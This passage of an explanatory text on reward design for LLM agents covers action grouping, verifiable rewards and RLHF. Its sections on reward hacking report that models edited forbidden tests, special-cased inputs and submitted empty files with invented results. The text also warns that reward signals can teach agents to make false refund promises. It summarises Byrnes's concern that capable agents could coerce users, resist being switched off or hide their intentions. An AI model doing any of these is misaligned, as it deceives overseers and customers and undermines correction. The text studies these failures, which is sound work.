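3. Give each allowed move its engine score, and give a fixed penalty to any answer that is malformed or not on the list.
4. If the engine's best move is among the answers, stop. If not, delete the moves the model has just tried and sample a new group from the shorter list.
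5. After a set number of rounds, update the model with GRPO on all the groups.

A made-up example shows why the deletions help. Suppose the model gives three moves 97% of its probability and the best move 0.1%. A group of eight answers then contains the best move less than 1% of the time. If training deletes the three moves after the model tries them, the best move's share of the remaining probability is 0.1 out of 3, or 3.3%, and the next group contains it about 24% of the time. This assumes that the model divides its probability among the remaining moves in the same proportions as before, which a real model given a new prompt may not do.

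Zhang and colleagues used the shrinking list to train the three- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. Both solved more of 10,000 held-out chess puzzles than the same models trained with plain GRPO on an equal number of attempts. The smaller model trained with the list even outscored the larger one trained without it. The models trained with the list also chose better moves in complete games against a weak engine. Practicing on a fixed collection of positions produced better puzzle solvers, while practicing on positions from games against an engine produced better players of whole games.

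All of this depends on a list of legal moves and an engine that can score each one in advance. There is no such list for replies to customers, and deleting replies wouldn't work either. If training forbade eight replies that the refund agent had already tried, the agent could change one word in each and send them again. A designer has to decide when two different texts count as the same action before ruling out what an agent has already tried or pooling what it has learned from those attempts.

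### Counting similar messages as one action

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ARIA*, let the agent write freely and group its messages by meaning afterwards. They call each group an *intention*. One round of training has six steps:

1. Let the current model play 1,000 games and record each final reward.
2. Turn every message, from either side, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
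3. Start with every message as its own cluster and keep merging the two closest clusters. This builds a tree, which can be cut to give any number of clusters.
4. Choose the number of clusters, k, with a measure called SplitScore.
5. Put two messages in the same group if they belong to the same cluster and the messages before them belong to the same sequence of clusters. Give every message in a group the group's average reward.
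6. Train the model to make each message more likely in proportion to that average.

In symbols, a message sent at step t of a game that ends at step T with reward R first receives R(h, a) = γ^(T−t) R, so earlier messages receive less. The average for a group S is then

$$\tilde R = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(h,a) \in S} R(h, a)$$

where a is the message and h is the conversation before it.

The refund agent might word the same offer in ten ways, with three of the ten conversations ending well. Without grouping, those three wordings get a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, so training favours the three even though the wording made no difference. With grouping, all ten get the average reward of 0.3. If each wording really has a 30% chance of success, the standard deviation is 0.46 for the outcome of one conversation but only 0.14 for the average of ten, so most of the variation that grouping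 removes here is luck.

Choosing k is the hard part. With too few clusters, different actions share a reward, and with too many, nearly every message is alone again. Standard measures of clustering quality recommended only two clusters for a price negotiation, because the messages were so alike. SplitScore instead measures how much the rewards change when one cluster splits in two:

$$\text{SplitScore}(k) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(h,a) \in D} \left| \tilde R^{(k+1)}(h,a) - \tilde R^{(k)}(h,a) \right|$$

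where D is the set of all recorded messages with their histories. Yang and colleagues take the smallest k for which this score and the next ten all stay below 0.01.

Suppose there are 1,000 messages, and a cluster of 100 with an average reward of 0.5 splits into 50 that always succeed and 50 that always fail. Each of the 100 rewards changes by 0.5, so the score is 0.05 and splitting continues. If the cluster had only 12 messages, the same perfect separation would score 0.006 and could fall below the threshold. SplitScore therefore tends to overlook rare but important distinctions, and might miss a serious mistake that the refund agent seldom makes.

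Requiring histories to match also limits the method. With 16 clusters, the number Yang and colleagues used to illustrate their bargaining data, the third message in a conversation can fall into any of 16³ = 4,096 groups. A thousand games can't fill most of those groups, so messages late in a conversation share rewards with fewer others.

### What averaging can hide

Suppose instead that a group contains five refunds the agent made after checking a receipt, all of them right, and five it made without checking, all of them wrong. Every refund gets the group's average reward of 0.5, so the agent earns no more for checking than for not checking. More data won't help, because a thousand refunds of each kind would still average 0.5.

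ARIA might avoid this mistake. If the agent checks the receipt in a separate step that has its own cluster, the histories differ and the refunds fall into different groups. But if "I've looked at your receipt" and "I've looked at your message" end up in one cluster, the difference disappears. Numbers may cause similar trouble, since offers of $40 and $60 can be worded almost identically. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings may miss fine differences in behaviour, and that real intentions may overlap.

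*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) sets out the exact form of the condition for merging actions safely. Two state-action pairs are equivalent, and can be merged without loss, if they earn the same reward and are equally likely to lead to each group of equivalent states. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) notes that the best policy for the resulting smaller problem carries over to the full one, and *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) proves that training on the smaller problem is equivalent to training on the full one.

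Real messages are rarely exact equivalents, so ARIA's theory uses an approximate version called *ε-bisimulation*. Two actions a and a′ meet it if, for every history h,

$$|r(h,a) - r(h,a')| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\text{TV}}\big(P(\cdot \mid h,a),\, P(\cdot \mid h,a')\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The first part means that their immediate rewards differ by at most ε. In the second, P is the probability of what happens next, and D_TV is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two actions. With ε = 0.02, for example, two wordings of an offer could differ by at most two percentage points in how often the customer accepts.

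If all the actions in each cluster meet this condition, the error that averaging introduces into the training updates is at most proportional to ε. The proof uses a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) on the difference in long-run value between two actions. With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 0.8, which is too loose to be useful when rewards run from 0 to 1. But if a task gives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end, the difference is at most 2ε, or 0.04.

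If refunds with and without a check were grouped together, ε would have to be 1 and the theorem would give no guarantee. ARIA forms its clusters from embeddings and does not test whether they meet the theorem's condition. The condition also compares two actions after the same history, while ARIA averages over different histories that share the same labels. If the state includes the transcript, as it usually does for a language model, two different texts never lead to the same next state, so the condition can hold only if the state leaves out the wording and keeps things like the customer's decision and the shop's records.

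Yang and colleagues also make two claims about *variance*, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their mean. They prove that replacing rewards with group averages never increases the variance of the rewards. This is true of any grouping, even a random one. In the receipt example, the variance falls from 0.25 to zero, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from. The drop in reward variance they found in all four of their tasks is therefore weak evidence that their groups were good.

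They claim that the training updates become less noisy too. An update multiplies a text's reward by a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the model to make that text more likely. The claim holds if, within each group, the size of the gradient is independent of the reward. It doesn't hold in general, because the proof leaves out a term that can be negative when the two are correlated.

Averaging rewards within a group can make the updates noisier, even with only two texts. Suppose their gradients have sizes 4 and 1 and their rewards are 0 and 1. The updates are 4 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. After averaging, both rewards are 0.5, so the updates are 2 and 0.5. Their mean rises to 1.25 and their variance more than doubles, to 0.56. In practice, texts with larger gradients could plausibly earn lower rewards. The log-probability of a text is a sum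 over its tokens, so longer texts tend to have larger gradients, and long, rambling messages may well fail more often. ARIA's own updates may not have become noisier, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

### How much grouping helped

The experiments used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. In *Bargaining*, two players divide a sum of money that loses value with each round, and in *Negotiation* they haggle over a price. The opponents were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the score was the share of games in which the agent did better than its opponent. In *Twenty Questions*, the agent had to identify one of 157 words by asking yes-or-no questions, and in *Guess My City* it had to identify one of 100 cities by asking questions of any kind.

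There were six baselines. One imitated successful games. Two used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse examples, in one case whole games and in the other single messages. SPAG applied PPO to recorded games, StarPO applied GRPO to new ones, and ArCHer used a hierarchical method. The figures are percentages:

| Task | Untrained model | Best baseline | ARIA, one round | ARIA, three rounds |
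|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 29.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 58.0 |
| Negotiation | 38.3 | 42.4 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| Twenty Questions | 27.5 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 34.5 |
| Guess My City | 13.5 | 17.5 | 29.0 | 36.0 |

ARIA did best in every task, but the average gain of 9.95 points that Yang and colleagues report overstates its advantage. After three rounds, ARIA beat the best baseline in each task by almost exactly that much on average, but by then it had trained on 3,000 games per scenario, while the baselines that learn from recorded games had trained on 1,000. After one round, with the same number of games, its average lead was 4.6 points. Its lead in Twenty Questions was then half a point, or one game in 200, and only Guess My City showed a large gain. However, ArCHer and StarPO had played 4,800 games and still did worse than one round of ARIA.

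Two of the printed averages for the guessing games are also wrong. ArCHer's scores of 26.0 and 10.0 average 18.0, not 16.25, and StarPO's scores of 27.5 and 10.5 average 19.0, not 16.0. The paper reports that ARIA leads by 9.82 points in these games, which matches the gap between one round of ARIA and the average of the baselines and the untrained model. Correcting the two averages reduces the lead to 9.14 points.

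ARIA's performance depended heavily on k, the number of clusters. With the SplitScore threshold at 0.1, Bargaining got four clusters and Negotiation two, and ARIA's average over the two games fell from 49.5% to 40.9%. With the threshold at 0.001, both games got 100 clusters and the average was 41.2%. Both averages were below the 46.2% of the better DPO baseline. Developers who use ARIA on a new task should therefore expect to tune k.

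Model size mattered even more. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters improved from 36.7% to 56.5% on the two games, while the 1.5-billion version went from 9.1% to 10.2%. The smaller model almost never won at Bargaining, before training (0.02%) or after (0.01%). Grouping shares out the rewards from successful attempts, so when hardly any attempts succeed, the group averages are all close to zero.

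Later methods form groups differently. *BLPO* (2026) ignores only trivial differences between commands, such as capital letters and extra spaces. It keeps every object and argument distinct, so taking apple 1 and taking apple 2 remain different actions. It compares two commands only if they come from attempts at the same task and the agent had seen exactly the same thing before each. This is much less likely to mix good actions with bad ones, but it can't group two differently worded apologies, so it suits commands better than conversation. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) groups final answers by meaning and rewards each turn for making a well-supported group of answers more likely.

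### Varying the strategy instead of the wording

Grouping happens after the agent has written its messages, so it can't produce a success if all of them failed. *Strategy-Guided Exploration* (SGE), from Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues' *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), changes what the agent tries by having the model write a short strategy before each action, and then an action that follows it.

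The usual way to get more varied output is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable. For actions, the resulting differences often don't matter. In one task, a phone agent had to create a note with a name ending in ".txt", and the app offered ".md". The agent could only change the extension in a drop-down menu, but the untrained model kept tapping slightly different spots on the file name. When it wrote a strategy first, its taps spread over the whole dialogue box, and some opened the menu.

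SGE therefore uses a high temperature for the strategy and a lower one for everything after it. During training, after a failed attempt, SGE sometimes prompts the model to criticise the failed strategy, which it is shown, and write a new one. After a success, it sometimes prompts the model for a new strategy inspired by the one that worked. SGE updates the model with GRPO.

Szot and colleagues tested SGE on hard programming problems, on phone apps, on a simulated household robot and on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with 457 functions to call. The models had between three and eight billion parameters. These are the percentages of unseen tasks that they solved in one attempt:

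| Environment | Before training | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Phone apps | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Household robot | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| AppWorld | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

The models trained with plain GRPO also wrote a strategy before each action, so the gains come from the mixed temperatures and the reuse of earlier strategies. Some of the test sets were small. The phone test had 30 tasks, so the gap there is four or five tasks.

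The programming results on the training problems are the most relevant to the search difficulty. The untrained model solved 69% of these problems at least once in 2,048 attempts each. The best rival method ended at 64%, measured on single attempts, which is consistent with the worry that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. SGE reached 73%, so it must have taught the model to solve some problems that the untrained model had failed in all 2,048 attempts.

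SGE still needs a capable model. In a test on programming problems that a four-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 256 attempts each, SGE helped models with four and eight billion parameters, but a model with 600 million solved almost none of them with or without it. Writing a strategy before every action also slows the agent, which a waiting customer would notice.

Since SGE doesn't average rewards over messages with similar meanings, it can't mix the rewards for refunds made with and without a check. But all four environments could automatically detect whether the agent had succeeded. With a refund agent, SGE could explore strategies like "ask what went wrong" and "promise a refund to end the conversation" alike. If the reward depended only on how satisfied the customer sounded, SGE could help the agent discover the false promise sooner.

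## Scoring the result with an automatic check

A method that groups messages by meaning has to decide which messages are alike. A check on the result avoids that decision. It looks only at what an attempt produced, such as a number, a working program or a changed database, and gives every attempt with the same result the same reward:

$$r(x, y) = v(x, g(y))$$

Here y is the agent's attempt at task x, g(y) is its result, and v is the check, which usually returns 1 or 0. For a mathematics problem, the check only has to recognise the correct answer, however the agent derived it. Researchers call this approach *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it keeps the objective used for training on human feedback but replaces the learned reward model with a check.

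An automatic check scores only the result, so it misses other things that matter. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward reduces many different behaviours to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same reward.

### Answers, tests and proofs

The simplest check compares a final answer with a known one. The training data for *DeepSeek-R1* included 26,000 mathematics questions. The model had to put its answer in a set place, such as a box, and received a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. There were also 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. A model that guesses at random gets 12.5% to 25% of these right, so in a group of 16 guesses, two to four on average earn the full reward, and whatever reasoning came before them is rewarded too.

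The usual check for programs is a set of *unit tests*, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Good tests take work to create. For 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used known correct solutions to throw out faulty tests and selected tests that caught known wrong solutions.

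DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the data because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. A *proof checker* such as Lean can do this for proofs written in a formal language by checking that each step follows from the rules of logic. But somebody may still formalise the theorem wrongly, in which case the agent may earn its reward by proving a statement that is true but useless.

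### A database reward for the refund agent

An agent that works in a shop's software may have no final answer to match, but it leaves records. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, score a conversation by comparing the final database with the one that should result, and by searching the agent's messages for required facts. For the refund agent, the reward would be

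$$r = \mathbf{1}[D_{\text{end}} = D^*] \times \prod_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}[w \text{ appears in the agent's messages}]$$

where D_end is the shop's database when the conversation ends, D* is the database as it should be, and W is a list of facts the customer needs. Each **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If only one of these is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. The agent succeeds if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can word its questions in any way and look up records in any order. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that many trajectories are correct under this kind of check, as long as they lead to the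 target state. But the search for required facts is crude, because an agent that swapped the two amounts would still pass.

The comparison also works only if each task has exactly one right outcome. Yao, Shinn and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that the shop's policy allowed only one outcome, and they ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities.

The customer who demands a refund after 35 days shows a further problem. The shop should refuse, so the correct database is identical to the one at the start. If W is empty, an agent that never replies earns the full reward, and so does one that promises a refund and doesn't issue it. *UI-Mate* (2026), which builds training tasks for agents that operate software through its screens, requires every check R to satisfy

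$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

where E₀ is the state at the start and E* is a correct final state. The shop could meet this condition by requiring the agent to record the refusal and its reason. Silence would then earn nothing, but a false promise accompanied by the right record would still earn 1. *UI-Mate* therefore also stress-tests each check to see whether it captures the instruction.

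The software that runs the check can have bugs too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose reward function reset the database to replay the reference solution, then never restored the agent's changes. The first score was unaffected, but any program that read the database afterwards got the wrong data. At least one attempt counted as a pass until the researchers fixed the code.

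### What DeepSeek rewarded and what it got

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for accuracy and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Neither score depended on the content of the reasoning. These rules scored about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates with 512 answers each. The model scored 77.9% on the 2024 mathematics competition, and 86.7% when it answered each question repeatedly and submitted its most common answer.

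The rules did not reward readability, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the company first trained the model on thousands of readable examples. It also added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered performance. For general requests, such as writing, it used learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

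DeepSeek tested the model before and after each stage. AIME is a mathematics competition, Codeforces is a programming site that rates competitors, and the other two benchmarks estimate how much users would like the answers.

| Benchmark | Before rule-based stage | After | Before final mixed stage | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
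| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (%) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The rule-based stage raised the mathematics score by 15 points but had little effect on scores that estimate how much users would like the answers. Those scores rose sharply only when DeepSeek added reward models for general requests. The ArenaHard gain may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek used ArenaHard's judging format to build the training data for its helpfulness reward model.

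Testing a change to a large software project takes a long time, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 improved little on its predecessor on these tasks.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and tests for tasks that are easy to check. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself now judges answers against written criteria, replacing a reward model that output a single number. The reward also includes a length penalty that varies with how long the model is meant to reason. DeepSeek-R1's final stage added up different rewards to train one model. For V4, DeepSeek instead used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then merged more than ten of them. In the merging step, the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them.

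*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even an exact check of whether an answer is correct does not determine what to reward or by how much, since a developer may also care about style, consistency or length.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

If a program is tested only on whether 7, 10 and 13 are prime, it can pass by storing those three answers. This is called *special-casing*, and the reward is the same as for a program that works for every number.

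Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models cheat in this and other ways by making honest success impossible:

1. Take programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, which asks for short programs, and SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software projects.
2. Have a language model make the tests contradict the task description, either by changing one expected result or by adding a test that conflicts with an existing one.
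3. Tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong.
4. Allow up to ten submissions and count any pass as cheating.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result. Claude models mostly edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases for particular inputs, created objects that compared as equal to anything, and counted a test's calls to a function so that the next call could return a different answer.

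Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero but also reduced the number of ordinary tasks that the models solved. Making the tests read-only prevented edits but not the other tricks. Letting the agent flag a faulty task for a human and quit reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. Prompting helped less in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in data analysis tasks and judged that seven frontier agents hacked the reward in 57.1% of runs. A prompt that stressed validity lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points.

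An impossible task leaves no honest way to pass, so we can learn little from the ImpossibleBench rates about ordinary programming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks that an agent could solve honestly, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agent could see tests that tested each feature separately, but not the tests that combined features. For a database program, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The measure was the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

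Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests differed widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden test scores. The gap that only one run in ten exceeded rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table.

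A program whose features work alone but fail together may just be badly built, so *SpecBench* goes too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking. The distinction hardly matters for designing a reward, though, because training on the visible tests would reinforce a bad design as much as a deliberate trick.

These studies tested finished models, so they don't show that training on checks causes the behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer by comparing two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after its initial training, exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. These rates match 1 and 25 exploits in 180 tasks per model, counting every task in a chain. The models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain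 the whole difference. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small model. It read the checking script, found that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. Across the benchmark, tightening the environment, for instance by removing access to the grader's files, eliminated 88% of exploits without lowering the success rate.

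### Correct records and false statements

Customer service agents can pass a database check without such tricks, even when they have broken the rules. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined *τ-bench* conversations by three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. They had GPT-5 judge whether each agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Depending on the model and the type of task, GPT-5 found at least one violation in between 27% and 78% of the conversations that had been scored as successes.

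That range covers much more than lies, and GPT-5 judged its own conversations as well as the others'. Counts like this also depend heavily on which rules they include. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a violation in 48 of 58 conversations with a perfect τ²-Bench score. But the most common violation across all its conversations was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which often harms nobody.

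Leaving an agent's statements out of the reward can be a deliberate choice. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained customer service agents on *τ-bench* tasks, with GPT-4o playing the customer. They removed the requirement to mention certain facts because it made correct tool use harder for the models to learn. Their reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. They argue, probably correctly, that this leaves the agent free to find its own approach and prevents it from earning points just for well-formed tool calls. But a false statement to the customer affects this reward only if it changes whether the agent completes the task.

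### Rewards from signals in the world

All of these checks need somebody to specify the right result for each task. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose a source of reward for tasks without an answer key. The world is full of measurable quantities, such as costs, sales, exam results and heart rates. A neural network would select and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. A simple version has two levels:

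$$r_w = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w F(\pi_w)$$

The s_i are the signals and the w_i are their weights. Training the agent on r_w produces the policy π_w, and F is the user's feedback on that policy. The agent can learn from the signals continually, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of training.

Suppose the shop rewards the refund agent with the customer's rating out of five, minus one point for every $20 it pays out. An honest refusal with a $10 credit gets a rating of 4 and a reward of 3.5. A false promise of a refund gets a rating of 5 and the shop pays out nothing, so the reward is 5 and the agent learns to make false promises. When complaints arrive a week later, the shop starts deducting three points for each. The false promise now gets a reward of 2, which is less than the honest refusal gets. But this correction works only for harm that somebody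 notices, and a customer who doesn't realise that a refund was too small won't complain.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the proposal would fail dangerously with a sufficiently capable agent. Byrnes says an agent could exploit the fitness reward by strapping the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise and preventing them from switching the agent off. Adding the user's feedback to the reward would give the agent a reason to coerce or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes also argues that adjusting the weights wouldn't help, because if every combination of signals is dangerous when an agent maximises it, a better way of choosing among them would still produce a dangerous reward.

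Developers usually fix a bad reward by stopping the agent, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while, then fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions. A later post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), extends the argument to any reward that depends only on outward behaviour. Under such a reward, punishing an agent for lying looks the same as punishing it for getting caught, and Byrnes thinks the agent will learn to avoid getting caught. As an alternative, Byrnes is studying rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking, as human social instincts seem to.

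In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver argues that feedback would make the system adapt, so an agent told to make paperclips would change course once it began to cause people distress. He adds that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that signs of distress are one more measurement that an agent could manipulate.

A stronger reply is that the objection depends on what the agent can do and how it learned. Byrnes accepts that today's language models get most of their behaviour from human text, and directs the argument at future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. A refund agent with 13 tools, which a KL penalty keeps close to its base model, can't force anyone to exercise. Byrnes concedes that rewarding only short-term results would also limit the danger, but this would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes also gives examples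 rather than a proof that every combination of signals is dangerous, and thinks a safe reward function probably exists, though nobody has found one.

The coding studies partly support both sides. Models already exploit measures far simpler than human fitness, as Byrnes would predict. But ordinary fixes, such as hiding the tests, removed most of the cheating, so noticing and correcting it still works on current models. The studies don't test Byrnes's main prediction, which is about agents capable enough to plan around the correction.

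### When a check on the result is enough

Scoring only the result works if the result includes everything that matters. Competition problems nearly meet this condition, because the user wants the answer and a clumsy derivation harms nobody. The condition fails in a conversation where the agent can mislead a customer without changing the records being checked.

The agent also must not be able to read or change the check. DeepSeek's competition problems had hidden tests, so a program couldn't store the answers in advance. Its 8,000 bug-fixing problems came with the failing tests, which gives a model more opportunity to write code that handles only the tested cases.

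Shortcuts must be rare compared with honest successes. If 1% of attempts succeed honestly and 2% use a shortcut that always passes, two thirds of the rewarded attempts are shortcuts, and GRPO gives both kinds the same advantage. If half of the attempts succeed honestly, the same shortcut accounts for only 4% of the rewarded attempts. Checks are therefore least trustworthy on the hardest tasks. Thaman also found that some finished models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones.

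Random errors in the check matter less than loopholes. If the check wrongly passes 2% of failures at random, a wrong answer earns 0.02 on average and a right one earns 1, so training still favours right answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but a loophole is still a problem because an agent can learn to use it every time.

Finally, the check must run fast enough to score millions of attempts, and the base model must sometimes pass it, because otherwise training has no successful attempts to reinforce.

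The refund agent's database check can meet these conditions for facts in the shop's records, such as whether the right customer received the right amount. The agent's messages need a separate score. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, checks the database in the same way and, in 30 cases, adds a yes-or-no criterion for the final reply. For the refund agent, the criterion could be that the reply truthfully tells the customer whether the shop has issued a refund.

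## Scoring with a model of human preferences

People can judge whether the refund agent replied tactfully to an angry customer, which a database check cannot do, but training may need scores for millions of replies. Developers therefore ask people which replies they prefer, using a sample of thousands, and train a *reward model* to predict those preferences. The reward model then scores everything the agent writes. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

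People usually compare two replies instead of scoring each one. A score of 7 out of 10 only has meaning relative to the other possible replies, and nobody can read 10^250 replies to decide what a 7 is. Two people may also use the scale differently. A comparison only requires a person to read two replies. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that comparisons are often easier and more reliable than scores.

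### From comparisons to a reward

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Have the model write two replies to the same prompt, ask a person which is better, and repeat this for many prompts.
2. Take a language model and replace its output layer, so that it gives one number for a prompt and reply.
3. Adjust this reward model so that the replies people preferred get higher numbers.
4. Train the policy to maximise the number, minus a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point.

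Step 3 uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(x, y_2) - R(x, y_1)\big)}$$

Here R is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are the replies. If a reply that offers a permitted remedy scores 2.0 and one that just repeats the policy scores 0.5, the predicted probability that a person prefers the remedy is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 82%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. This loss is 0.20 if the person chose the remedy and 1.70 if they chose the other reply, so surprising choices change the scores more.

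Only differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score would leave all the probabilities the same, so a score of 2.0 doesn't by itself mean that a reply is good. This is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score.

A more serious problem is that a comparison doesn't record why the person preferred one reply. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the reward model has to infer the reason from patterns across many comparisons. If the better refund replies also tended to be longer, the model could predict people's choices fairly well from length alone.

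### Scores for replies that nobody compared

The people in step 1 compared replies that the policy wrote before training. Step 4 changes the policy, so the reward model has to score replies unlike any in its data. Suppose people preferred 100-word replies to 30-word ones, and the reward model gives even higher scores to 1,000-word replies. The untrained policy almost never writes 1,000 words to a customer, so the error does no harm at first. But reinforcement learning searches for the replies that score highest, so it will eventually find these long ones.

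In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention seeing this in optimised policies, which wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better. Their main experiment measured how such damage grows. Having people grade every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human graders. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

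They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was *best-of-n*, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score:

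$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Both must be fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

As an invented example, take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25. Quality is then d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = α/2β = 2:

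| Responses drawn (n) | Distance d | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

With best-of-n sampling, ten responses already give most of the benefit, and drawing somewhat too many does little harm. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial policy, because each update starts from the result of the last. It also needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

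Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance.

### Newer tests of the curves

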